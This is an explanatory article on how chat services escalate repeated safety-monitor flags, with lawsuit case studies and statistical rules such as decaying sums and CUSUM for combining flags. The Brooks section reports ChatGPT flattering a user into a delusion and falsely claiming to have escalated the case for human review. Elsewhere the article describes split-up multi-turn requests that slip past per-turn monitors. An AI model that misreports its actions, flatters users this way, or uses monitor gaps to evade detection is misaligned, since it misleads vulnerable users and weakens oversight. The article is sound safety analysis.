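# What to do when a safety monitor keeps flagging the same conversation

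## From a flag to a response: the steps and the terms

A safety monitor is an automated system that runs alongside an AI chat service and scores what people write, and often what the model writes back, for signs of harm. The harm may be to others, as when a user asks for help planning an attack, or to the user, as when someone writes about suicide. When a score crosses a threshold, the monitor raises a flag. Companies that run such monitors include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Microsoft, which sells access to language models through its cloud business.

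A flag by itself changes nothing for the user. The service's designers have to decide what follows it, and the decision gets harder when the same conversation is flagged repeatedly. Twenty flags can come from a person working up to an attack or from a novelist whose violent plot triggers the same detector in every chapter. The possible responses range from a slightly more careful reply to a call to the police, and a response that is too weak or too strong can do harm.

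### One message through the pipeline

Suppose a man has spent an hour telling a chatbot about the manager who fired him. On the fifteenth turn (a turn is one user message and the model's reply), he asks what time the office car park usually empties.

The first step is scoring, and classifiers do most of it. Anthropic describes a classifier as a small AI model that scans the content of active conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also lists tools such as blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. The car-park question probably gets a low score, since it contains no threat. If that score is too low, few later steps will correct it. OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some content had got past its blocks, usually because the classifier had rated it as less severe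 than it was. In child-safety cases, OpenAI says its human experts look only when a classifier has flagged possible abuse. Other people can also report a conversation, but few outsiders ever see a private chat.

The threshold then turns the score into a yes or a no. The designers choose where to set it, and one service can use different thresholds for different people. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes "enhanced safety filters", a more sensitive setting that the company may temporarily apply to users who repeatedly break its rules. If the threshold is too high, the monitor misses the car-park question. If it is low enough to catch that sentence on its own, the monitor will also flag many people who only want to park. A flag can also get no response, as the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege happened at OpenAI.

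Next the service decides whether to combine the new flag or score with what came before. Under per-turn flagging, it judges each turn separately, so the car-park question passes. Under cumulative flagging, it judges the conversation so far, either by adding up flags or by scoring the whole text, so an hour of anger at one particular person counts.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines the conversations that get through when this step is missing. The conversation as a whole is harmful and every turn scores below the threshold for turns, but a score that takes in the history would cross a threshold set for conversations. One example is a user who breaks a prohibited procedure into small technical questions, each of them fine to answer. No turn is flagged, so a service that only counts flags does no better than one with no memory. Counting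 works better against people who keep trying the same thing. Microsoft gives the example of recurring jailbreak attempts (a jailbreak is wording meant to get a model past its restrictions), which raise its score for potential abuse because the repetition points to intent.

Designers also have to decide how far back the memory goes. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how ChatGPT could respond properly when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then opened another. By April 2026 it was describing patterns that appear only within a long conversation or across several. For developers who build products on Claude, Anthropic bases warnings on violations across the entire account, which may include messages from many people.

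A service that has planned its responses to flags in advance has an escalation ladder, an ordered set of responses from mild to severe with a rule for moving between them. OpenAI announced a fairly clear one on 30 October 2026. When recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will give more conservative answers on anything a user could misuse, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). If someone appears to be fixating on violence, ChatGPT will be able to end the chat automatically, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings, according to the Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). The more severe responses are bans and referrals to the police. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026,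 according to Constantin (2026) in *ChatGPT teen safety*.

Even with a ladder, the service can choose the wrong step. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), psychologists sorted responses in simulated conversations into four categories that apply well beyond mental health: proper escalation, under-escalation (too little for the risk), over-escalation (more than the message warranted) and no escalation. A service without a ladder tends to repeat the same response. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the risk remains and the user either pushes harder or leaves.

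The service needs to record whatever action it takes, because several of the rules above depend on what happened before. OpenAI can pause an account after several ended chats only if those chats have been counted. Anthropic promises to lift its stricter filters after a period with few or no violations, so it needs to know when violations occurred. Some services record violations as strikes, each of which counts towards a heavier penalty. Without a record, the man with the car-park question can close the window and start again in a new one, and his earlier flags won't count.

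At OpenAI, trained staff then assess the flagged conversation or account, along with the surrounding text and the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, find a violation, or pass the case on for a closer look. Reviewers can pick up on things a classifier can't detect, such as that the man only wants to collect his belongings without running into anyone. But they have to get to the conversation in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. The response can also come before any review, as when a chat is ended automatically and a person looks at it later or not at all.

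The last step is appeal. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* commits the company to reversing an enforcement action when an appeal succeeds. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts, received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans between January and June 2025. Some of these bans may not have begun with a flagged conversation, since Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons such as signing up from an unsupported country. The small number of reversals could mean that nearly all the bans were right or that the people handling appeals seldom looked closely, and the totals don't show which.

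A recruiter's post on OpenAI's user forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, illustrates the second possibility. The recruiter had been pasting in the résumés of candidates for jobs in offensive security, where people break into systems to test them. OpenAI closed the account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected the appeal with what looked like a form letter, and the recruiter doubts that anyone read the appeal. This is only the recruiter's account, and nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

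### When a flag is wrong

If the recruiter is right, the flag was a false positive, or false alarm, meaning a flag or response applied to a harmless conversation. How often this happens depends as much on the base rate, the share of all conversations that are harmful, flagged or not, as on the monitor. For most serious harms that share is tiny. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of the people active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning. (That is a share of users, not of conversations, and it still comes to some 1.2 million people.) When harm is this rare, even a monitor that rarely makes mistakes will flag a lot of harmless conversations, because there are so many of them.

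Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful. A reviewer opening a flagged case can use it to estimate how likely the case is to be real. People often confuse precision with the share of harmful conversations that the monitor catches, but a monitor can catch nearly all of them and still have poor precision if it also flags many harmless ones.

Both terms assume a definition of what counts as harmful, which is less obvious for suicide than it seems. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. A flag on any of the others is a false positive if it is meant to predict a death, but mostly not if it is meant to find people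 who could use some help. Anthropic uses the broader definition for its mildest measure, a banner with crisis helplines. Under its protocol, Claude's website shows the banner even when the user is asking how to help a friend or writing fiction that centres on suicide. That standard would be too broad for deciding when to send a police officer to someone's door.

### The responses, from mild to severe

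The table sets out the responses a service can choose from. Companies already use most of them. OpenAI says it typically responds to problematic content with a warning or a blocked reply, and bans users for egregious behaviour in a very limited set of circumstances. OpenAI (2025) also describes a router that sends sensitive conversations to another model as they happen. Anthropic reserves the right to throttle, suspend or end a user's access, according to the passage of its Usage Policy reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*.

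| Response | What it does to the user | Can the service undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| More careful reply | The model leaves out detail, asks about the purpose, offers help or declines. The user may not notice. | Yes, at the next turn |
| Warning | A notice tells the user that a message may break the rules. | Largely, though the user may already have become guarded or left |
| Fallback | A different, usually less capable, model answers the flagged request. | Yes, by switching back |
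| Rate limit | The user can send fewer messages in a given time. | Yes |
| Pause | The user cannot send messages for a set time, in one conversation or on the whole account. | It ends by itself, but the user has lost the time |
| Session termination | The conversation takes no new messages. The user can usually start another. | Only in part: reopening it does not take back the interruption |
| Human review | A trained person reads the conversation, perhaps without the user's knowledge. | No. The service can correct a wrong verdict, but the reader has read the text |
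| Account suspension | The user loses the service, and perhaps access to past work. | Yes, on appeal, after a delay |
| Handoff | A crisis line, a relative or the police learn of the case. | No |

The order is rough. A long suspension of an account that someone needs for work may do more harm than ending one conversation. Human review ranks so high because it intrudes on the user's privacy, even though the user doesn't notice it. It is also a step in the pipeline that a careful service would want to take before a suspension or a handoff.

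The first row covers several kinds of intervention. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) introduces *TrajSafe*, a monitor that advises the model writing the reply and never acts on the user's account. Its advice ranges from no intervention to outright refusal, with asking about the user's intent, shaping the content and steering towards another goal in between. The paper explains that it uses so many gradations because aggressive intervention makes a model refuse harmless requests too.

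### Why misuse and distress need different ladders

The steps in the table mostly take things away from the user, first detail, then speed, then the conversation, and finally the account. That makes sense for someone who wants to do harm, because each step leaves them with less to work with. If the flags turn out to be mistaken, the early steps will have taken little from an innocent user.

When someone is thinking about suicide, the service aims to provide more support as the danger grows, such as a warmer reply, a helpline number, and perhaps support from a relative who knows about the danger. Companies treat the two concerns differently. In 2025 OpenAI sent conversations about planned harm to others to a small team that could ban accounts and, if the threat was imminent, go to the police. Users who spoke of harming themselves got supportive language and crisis lines, and OpenAI did not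 refer their cases to the police, citing privacy. At Anthropic, a detection system separate from Claude triggers the helpline banner, and Claude can keep talking with the user in the meantime.

Applying the misuse ladder to a person in distress may hurt them by cutting them off. Saltz and Leibowicz write that ending the conversation, and so abandoning someone in a crisis, may constitute harm. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They reason from psychotherapy, where a therapist who breaks off treatment without any transition commits an ethical breach. They propose a staged ending in which the chatbot acknowledges the distress, explains its limits and works out a next step with the user. Their argument is plausible, but it rests on analogy. They present their paper as a conceptual framework, and their main illustration is one anonymous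 social media post, so the paper doesn't measure how often cut-offs hurt people, or how badly.

Keeping the conversation open is also risky. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a chat grows long, so a model that first pointed to a hotline might, many messages later, give an answer it should never have given. A handoff is not always safe either. One of the unsolved problems in Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* is that some users would rather talk to the AI than go to a human service. Saltz and Leibowicz add that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold.

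The ladders also differ in how they de-escalate. A strike for attempted misuse can reasonably stay on the record for months, because it is evidence of what a person is willing to do. Suicidal risk changes faster and can rise and fall within one conversation, so a running total of distress flags can easily reflect a state the user is no longer in.

A single conversation can raise more than one concern. Gizmodo mentions a murder-suicide in Connecticut that news coverage had linked to ChatGPT, and in such a case the person who threatens someone else is also in danger. Suppose the man with the car-park question adds that he does not expect to be around next week. Under one ladder the service should now restrict him, and under the other it should stay with him. For a while it can do both by refusing anything about the building or the manager's movements while it keeps talking and shows a helpline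 on the screen. It can't do both once it reaches a step that cuts off contact altogether. OpenAI's plan to end chats automatically when someone fixates on violence is such a step, and some of the people it cuts off will probably be in danger themselves.

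## Cases in which flags led to no action, or to the wrong one

By the time OpenAI announced that plan, it had spent more than a year defending lawsuits over conversations that ended in a death or some other serious harm. Four cases have enough of a public record to show which step went wrong. All four involve ChatGPT, probably more because so many people use it than because OpenAI is unusually careless. These cases became public only because something went badly wrong, while flagged conversations that reviewers handle well stay private, so the cases can show how a pipeline fails but not how often.

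Much of the evidence comes from lawsuit complaints, which lawyers write to win cases. The complaints contain allegations rather than findings, and OpenAI holds most of the records that could confirm or refute them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged sixteen. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In the amended complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc*, their law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The lawyers say the flags rose from two or three messages a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

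A cumulative rule could miss a rise from three flags a week to 20, depending on what it counts. The lawyers also say that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, so his use grew about as fast as the flags did. A monitor that tracked the flagged share of his messages might have registered hardly any change.

On the last morning, Adam uploaded a photograph of a noose, and the moderation system scored it at 0% for self-harm. By then, according to the complaint, his chats included 42 discussions of hanging. The system presumably scored the picture without that history. A service waiting for one decisive flag would have had nothing to act on at the most dangerous moment, so a response had to be based on the flags from the preceding months.

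It is not clear whether anyone saw those flags at the time. The lawyers describe the scores as records that OpenAI's systems made while Adam was chatting. But they attribute the photograph's score to OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that outside developers can also use, so the lawyers may have produced some of the figures afterwards by running his saved chats through it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, reported that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching chats for signs of self-harm or distress. So either the scores existed and it was nobody's job to look at them, or OpenAI wasn't computing them for this purpose.

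OpenAI answers that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. That and everything the Raines allege can both be true. If someone has been directed to help a hundred times and the number of flags is still rising, that is a sign that the response isn't working and that the service should try another one.

The lawyers blame the lack of stronger action on OpenAI's instructions to the model. They allege that, from May 2024, OpenAI told ChatGPT to give users who discussed suicide a space to feel heard, and never to "change or quit the conversation". Ending the chat abruptly might also have hurt Adam, but OpenAI could have kept it open while a trained person read it or contacted a parent. The lawyers say ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was sixteen.

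The replies were also a weak safeguard on their own, because they can become less safe as a chat grows longer. The lawyers cited test results from a safety document that OpenAI published for a later model, GPT-5. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on a test about self-harm instructions when OpenAI used single prompts, but 73.5% on dialogues of several turns. The second test may have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop.

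The Raines' case has not moved far, and they do not appear to have a trial date. The Superior Court of California (2026) listed it among the suits covered by a petition for joint handling, which a San Francisco judge granted on 30 January 2026. *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (Daily Journal, 2026) counted 13 suits in the group. *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (MLex, 2026) counted 12, and reported that they would be paused until the court had assigned a trial judge. At a hearing in July, plaintiffs' lawyers said that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Swift expected the litigation to last for years. By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 suits (Focal News, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco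 Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). OpenAI also faces separate suits that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a Canadian user who had been having conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether OpenAI should tell the police, according to a letter that O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent to Canada's AI minister. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because, O'Leary wrote, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

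On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and died by suicide. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) relays this police account from the Guardian.

The ban closed one account, so OpenAI could no longer monitor what the user wrote there. OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return missed her second account. The company found it only after the shooter's name had become public, and then passed it to the police. O'Leary's letter doesn't give the date the shooter opened the second account or describe anything she wrote in it, so the account may or may not have contained more warning signs.

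The response stopped too early, but the two sides disagree about why. In O'Leary's account, the reviewers applied a threshold that was too narrow. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 21 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the province claims that members of the safety team recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The source for this claim is whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

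The two explanations call for different fixes. If the criteria were the problem, OpenAI can rewrite them, and it says it has. It no longer expects a user to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the account to the police if it discovered it today. But if executives overruled a sound recommendation, new criteria will help only if they bind the executives too. The chat history would at least show how plain the danger was in June 2025, but British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share it with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

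In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine its criteria "several months ago", which would put at least some of that work before the attack. She doesn't mention anyone reviewing the accounts OpenAI had closed under the old criteria. When a company lowers a threshold, the obvious cases to review first are those that fell just short of the old one, and this account may have been one of them.

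*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's assertion that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (the RCMP is Canada's national police force). "Could have" seems fair, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Some eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, and nobody can know what officers would have done in June with a report of violent chats that perhaps named no target and no date.

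### The stalking suit

In Edelson PC's complaint *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman suing under a pseudonym describes a case in which the automated system took firm action and a person then reversed it. The complaint concerns a former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur who had come to believe that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. He allegedly used ChatGPT to write clinical-looking reports that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous. He sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

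In August 2025, Doe alleges, OpenAI's system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated his account. The next day a member of the safety team reviewed the account, which contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats naming people he was stalking. The reviewer decided that the deactivation had been a mistake, and OpenAI restored the account without any restriction or warning. (A heading in the same complaint says that he got it back two days later.)

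Doe reported him to OpenAI on 13 November. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised to act and then did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies over bomb threats and an armed assault. A court ruled him unfit to stand trial and sent him to a mental health facility, which was due to release him when Doe sued on 9 April.

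Doe's lawyers don't give the reviewer's reasons, but the flag's name suggests a possible explanation. Someone who opens a case labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons" will look for chemical or biological weapons. If they find a man obsessed with sleep apnea and his ex-girlfriend, they may correctly conclude that the label is wrong and then go on to decide that the account is fine. This is a guess, but designers can easily guard against the mistake by asking reviewers separately whether the flag was right and whether anything else in the account is dangerous.

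The alleged reversal also restored the account in full. OpenAI could have applied stricter filters, or added a note that sent the account back to a reviewer after any further sign of trouble. Such a note would have mattered in November, when the target of the stalking wrote in. Her report and the August flag together were much stronger evidence than either alone, but nothing in Doe's allegations indicates that anyone connected them.

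Some of these allegations have firmer support than others. Doe had no direct access to the chat logs when she sued. Her lawyers worked from the reports he had sent her, his descriptions of his chats, and his emails with OpenAI that he had copied her on. She probably learned of the deactivation and the reversal from those emails, which are less likely to show what the reviewer read or thought.

OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). This seems to conflict with the reply Doe says she received in November, unless "the situation" means only the man's release or the threat of a lawsuit. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May, and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April.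 The order was temporary and was not a finding that the reviewer had been wrong. Until the hearing, though, OpenAI could not lift this suspension on its own, the way its reviewer had allegedly lifted the one in August.

### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario with no history of mental illness, had used ChatGPT for emails and other work tasks for nearly two years without trouble, according to his complaint in *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Over three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. The exchange lasted about 300 hours and exceeded a million words. He stopped believing this after checking his ideas with Google's Gemini.

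Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcript and published an analysis of it that October. He ran part of it through classifiers that OpenAI had built with MIT and released to the public. Unlike most monitors, these look for problems in the chatbot's messages instead of the user's. The sample was 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed the user's "uniqueness".

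These high shares come from a single transcript, which Adler picked because it had gone wrong. To know whether the classifiers could have singled Brooks out, we would also need their results on ordinary chats with the same model, which tended to flatter users in general. If half of all conversations scored this high, the scores would reflect that tendency rather than any particular danger to Brooks. Still, the result shows that a long delusional exchange can produce strong signals in the chatbot's messages, even when nothing the user writes would trigger a flag for violence or self-harm. OpenAI had not committed to using the classifiers. Adler described their signal as "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" in an interview with Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

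Up to this point, the fault resembles the one in the Raine case. Another failure followed when Brooks realised what was happening and told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and a few hours later that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) explains that neither statement was true. ChatGPT could not see whether the automatic monitor had flagged anything, and it had no way to start a human review. Its replies were so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether it had added such a feature. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

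Falsely claiming to have escalated a case can be worse than honestly refusing to, because a user who believes staff are already reading the case has less reason to look for help elsewhere. Brooks was sceptical enough to write to OpenAI's support team himself. After some automated messages, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. He wrote back that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked for the safety or legal team. The next reply was a generic message about chatbots making mistakes. Adler also mentions a user in distress who believed he was reaching OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT and died that April in a confrontation with the police.

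OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had been using an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, such as by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks in long sessions. The statement did not address the invented report. According to The Logic, Brooks has since sued in Los Angeles, and his allegations include the chatbot's false claim about a flag. Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design* reports that OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

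### The four faults compared

| Case | The fault | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Raine | No response was attached to the flag | Alleged. Reporting that OpenAI was not yet searching chats for self-harm points the same way |
| Tumbler Ridge | The response stopped at a ban | OpenAI confirms the ban, the missing referral and the second account. Who decided against calling the police is in dispute |
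| Stalking suit | A reviewer wrongly reversed a deactivation | Alleged, probably with emails from OpenAI behind part of it |
| Brooks | The promised escalation did not exist | The transcript contains the promise, and OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT had no such ability |

A more sensitive monitor would not have fixed any of these faults. It might have flagged Adam's last photograph, but if the Raines are right, that flag would have led to no action, like the 377 others. In the Tumbler Ridge and stalking cases, the monitor had already raised a flag when people made the decisions now in dispute.

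The fixes differ in how much they would burden other users. Responding to repeated self-harm flags would mean intervening with many teenagers who write dark things but are in no danger. A lower threshold for calling the police would send officers to the homes of some people who were only venting. Making deactivations harder to reverse would burden users like the recruiter who says OpenAI closed an account over candidates' résumés. The fixes for the Brooks case would not burden harmless users. OpenAI could train ChatGPT not to claim that it has alerted anyone, and give users a report button that reaches a person, though the button would need staff behind it.

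Fixing one step also makes the outcome depend more on the next. If OpenAI had sent every one of Adam's flags to human reviewers, they would have needed to open the case in time, read the flags together, and have something to offer him beyond the advice he had already received a hundred times. A reviewer who read each flag separately might have dismissed most of them, since more than half scored 50% or lower.

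## Adding up flags over a conversation

Weak flags can be stronger evidence together than separately, but a service needs a rule for combining them. The rules range from a simple count to a model that rereads the whole conversation after every message, and they differ greatly in how many harmless users they flag.

An invented example shows the differences more clearly. Suppose a chat service handles 1,000,000 conversations a day, each 20 turns long. One in 1,000 is harmful, so 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. The monitor flags 20% of the turns in a harmful conversation and 0.5% of the turns in a harmless one. Suppose also, for now, that the turns are independent, so a flag on one turn doesn't make a flag on the next more likely.

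### Counting flags

Per-turn flagging acts on any flag. If the monitor flags a given turn with probability p, the chance of at least one flag in n turns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a harmful conversation, the chance of at least one flag in 20 turns is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8%, so the rule catches about 988 of the 1,000. For a harmless one, the monitor wrongly flags only one turn in 200, but over 20 turns the chance of at least one flag rises to 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%. That comes to about 95,300 false alarms a day, so precision is 1%.

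The obvious remedy is to wait for several flags. Let xₜ be 1 if the monitor flags turn t and 0 if it doesn't. The service then acts when the last n turns contain at least k flags:

xₜ₋ₙ₊₁ + … + xₜ ≥ k

The chance that this happens in a conversation of n turns is the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j turns out of n. With n = 20, the example gives these results:

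| Flags required | Harmful conversations caught (of 1,000) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 988 | 95,300 | 1% |
| 2 | 931 | 4,470 | 17% |
| 3 | 794 | 134 | 86% |
| 4 | 589 | 3 | over 99% |

Requiring three flags instead of one means missing 194 more harmful conversations, but it removes more than 95,000 false alarms. A monitor that acted on single flags would have to be very accurate to match that, flagging only about one harmless turn in 150,000 while still flagging 7.6% of harmful turns.

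Waiting for three flags delays detection. By the fifth turn, the any-flag rule has caught 672 of the harmful conversations and the three-flag rule has caught 58. By the tenth, the figures are 893 and 322. If the harm is done at turn 6, the three-flag rule will usually trigger too late.

The rule also needs its window. Without it, a service would count every flag from the start of a conversation, and long conversations would be more likely to reach three by accident. The chance is 0.013% in a harmless conversation of 20 turns, but about 8% in one of 200 turns. Heavy users would then get most of the false alarms just because they talk more.

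### Letting old flags fade

A window drops a flag all at once when it becomes n turns old. A decaying sum lets it fade instead:

Sₜ = d × Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ

Here d is a number between 0 and 1, and the service acts when Sₜ crosses a threshold. With d = 0.9, a flag loses half its weight in six to seven turns. Three flags in a row bring the sum to 2.71, while three flags at turns 1, 10 and 20 bring it to only 1.48. The monitor's score can also replace the yes-or-no flag, so that a message flagged with 90% confidence counts for more than one at 55%.

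*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes one system of this kind, THRD, as a time-decayed score that combines the risk of the current turn, the history of the conversation and an evaluation of the model's reply. According to *THRD* (2026), the system evaluates the reply after the user has received it and uses the result in its decision at the next turn. The reasoning is that one partly helpful reply seldom completes the harm but does show where the conversation is heading. This is reasonable for a slow attack, but the evaluation comes too late if the reply just sent was enough to complete the harm.

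Decay suits distress flags, which go out of date quickly. The case for using it on misuse flags is weaker, because it discards evidence. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of limiting memory on detecting when an attacker had switched to a method the defenders had never seen, though it used streams of attack prompts rather than single chats. The paper's own rule, Persist-3, averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm when that average stays above a threshold three times in a row, so only the last 12 prompts can affect it. It detected 45.8% of the switches. A detector that accumulated evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8% under the same limits on false alarms. When the researchers cut that detector's memory to ten prompts, it detected only 37.7%.

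Keeping old evidence clearly helped in that test. But every prompt in those streams was an attack, so the test couldn't show how often old flags would be held against innocent users.

Once Persist-3 has raised an alarm, it escalates every later prompt in the stream, for example to a stricter review, even after the evidence behind the alarm has left its window. In a replay of stored attacks, adding it to an existing filter raised the share of otherwise successful attacks that the system intercepted from 39.7% to 47.1%, assuming that escalation prevents the harmful reply. Keeping the alarm on makes sense against an attacker, who could otherwise switch off the defence with a few innocuous prompts. In an ordinary chat, however, an alarm at turn 6 would determine how the service treats the user for the rest of the conversation. Mishra and colleagues recommend a milder approach, clearing the alarm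 only after a sustained period of low risk. With either approach, the service needs a procedure for resetting the score.

### Weighing flags against quiet turns

Counts and decaying sums treat a turn without a flag as no news, although it is mild evidence that the conversation is harmless. A running log-likelihood ratio takes it into account. At each turn, the service asks how much more likely the monitor's output would be if the conversation were harmful than if it were harmless, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a total:

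Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + ln [ P(xₜ if harmful) / P(xₜ if harmless) ]

In the example, a flag adds ln(0.20 / 0.005), or 3.69, and a quiet turn subtracts 0.22, so about 17 quiet turns cancel one flag. To turn the total into a probability, the service adds the logarithm of the starting odds, which is −6.91 if one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. A conversation with three flags in the first five turns then has a 98% chance of being harmful, while one with exactly three flags spread over 20 turns has a 61% chance, although the three-flag rule treats them the same.

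The statistician Abraham Wald turned this total into a decision rule in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. The designer picks a tolerable false alarm rate α and miss rate β. The test raises an alarm when Lₜ reaches ln[(1 − β)/α], clears the conversation as harmless when Lₜ falls to ln[β/(1 − α)], and otherwise continues to the next turn. This works well for inspecting a batch of goods, which stays the same throughout, but a conversation changes. With α at 0.01% and β at 20%, the test would clear any conversation in the example after eight quiet turns and monitoring would end, but the man asked about the car park on his fifteenth turn.

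CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a variant that the statistician Ewan Page published in 1954 for detecting the moment at which a process changes. It never clears anyone. It only refuses to let the total fall below zero:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + the same step as before)

Harmless turns, however many, don't offset later flags. In the example, with an alarm threshold of 10, any three flags within seven turns set off the alarm, as do any four flags in a 20-turn conversation.

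*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat monitor built around this rule. The monitor converts each turn's risk score into log-odds, subtracts κ, the average log-odds in harmless conversations, and adds the result to the running sum. The full monitor caught 88.7% of attacks and raised false alarms on 7.9% of harmless conversations. Without CUSUM, it caught 93.8% of attacks, but false alarms rose to 13.8%. Accumulating evidence therefore cut false alarms by more than two-fifths and lowered the detection rate by about five percentage points. This is the same trade-off as in the table above, but a much less favorable one.

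The 7.9% looks optimistic for a real service, for two reasons. First, a language model wrote the harmless test conversations, and the researchers regenerated any in which one of three safety classifiers flagged a turn, which removed the kind of harmless conversation most likely to set off a monitor. Second, if the service sets κ to the harmless average, the upward and downward steps in a harmless chat cancel out on average, and a sum that can't go below zero will then tend to creep upwards as the chat goes on. The likelihood-ratio version avoids this because its average step in a harmless conversation is clearly negative (−0.20 in the example). The test conversations averaged about five turns, too few for the creep to show, but it would show in an exchange like Allan Brooks's, which lasted 300 hours.

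### When the flags share a cause

So far we have assumed that flags are independent. Now suppose that 1% of the harmless conversations resemble a crime writer's, and that the monitor flags 20% of turns in these 9,990 conversations, as it does in the harmful ones. The three-flag rule still catches 794 harmful conversations, but its false alarms rise from 134 to about 8,060, so precision falls from 86% to 9%.

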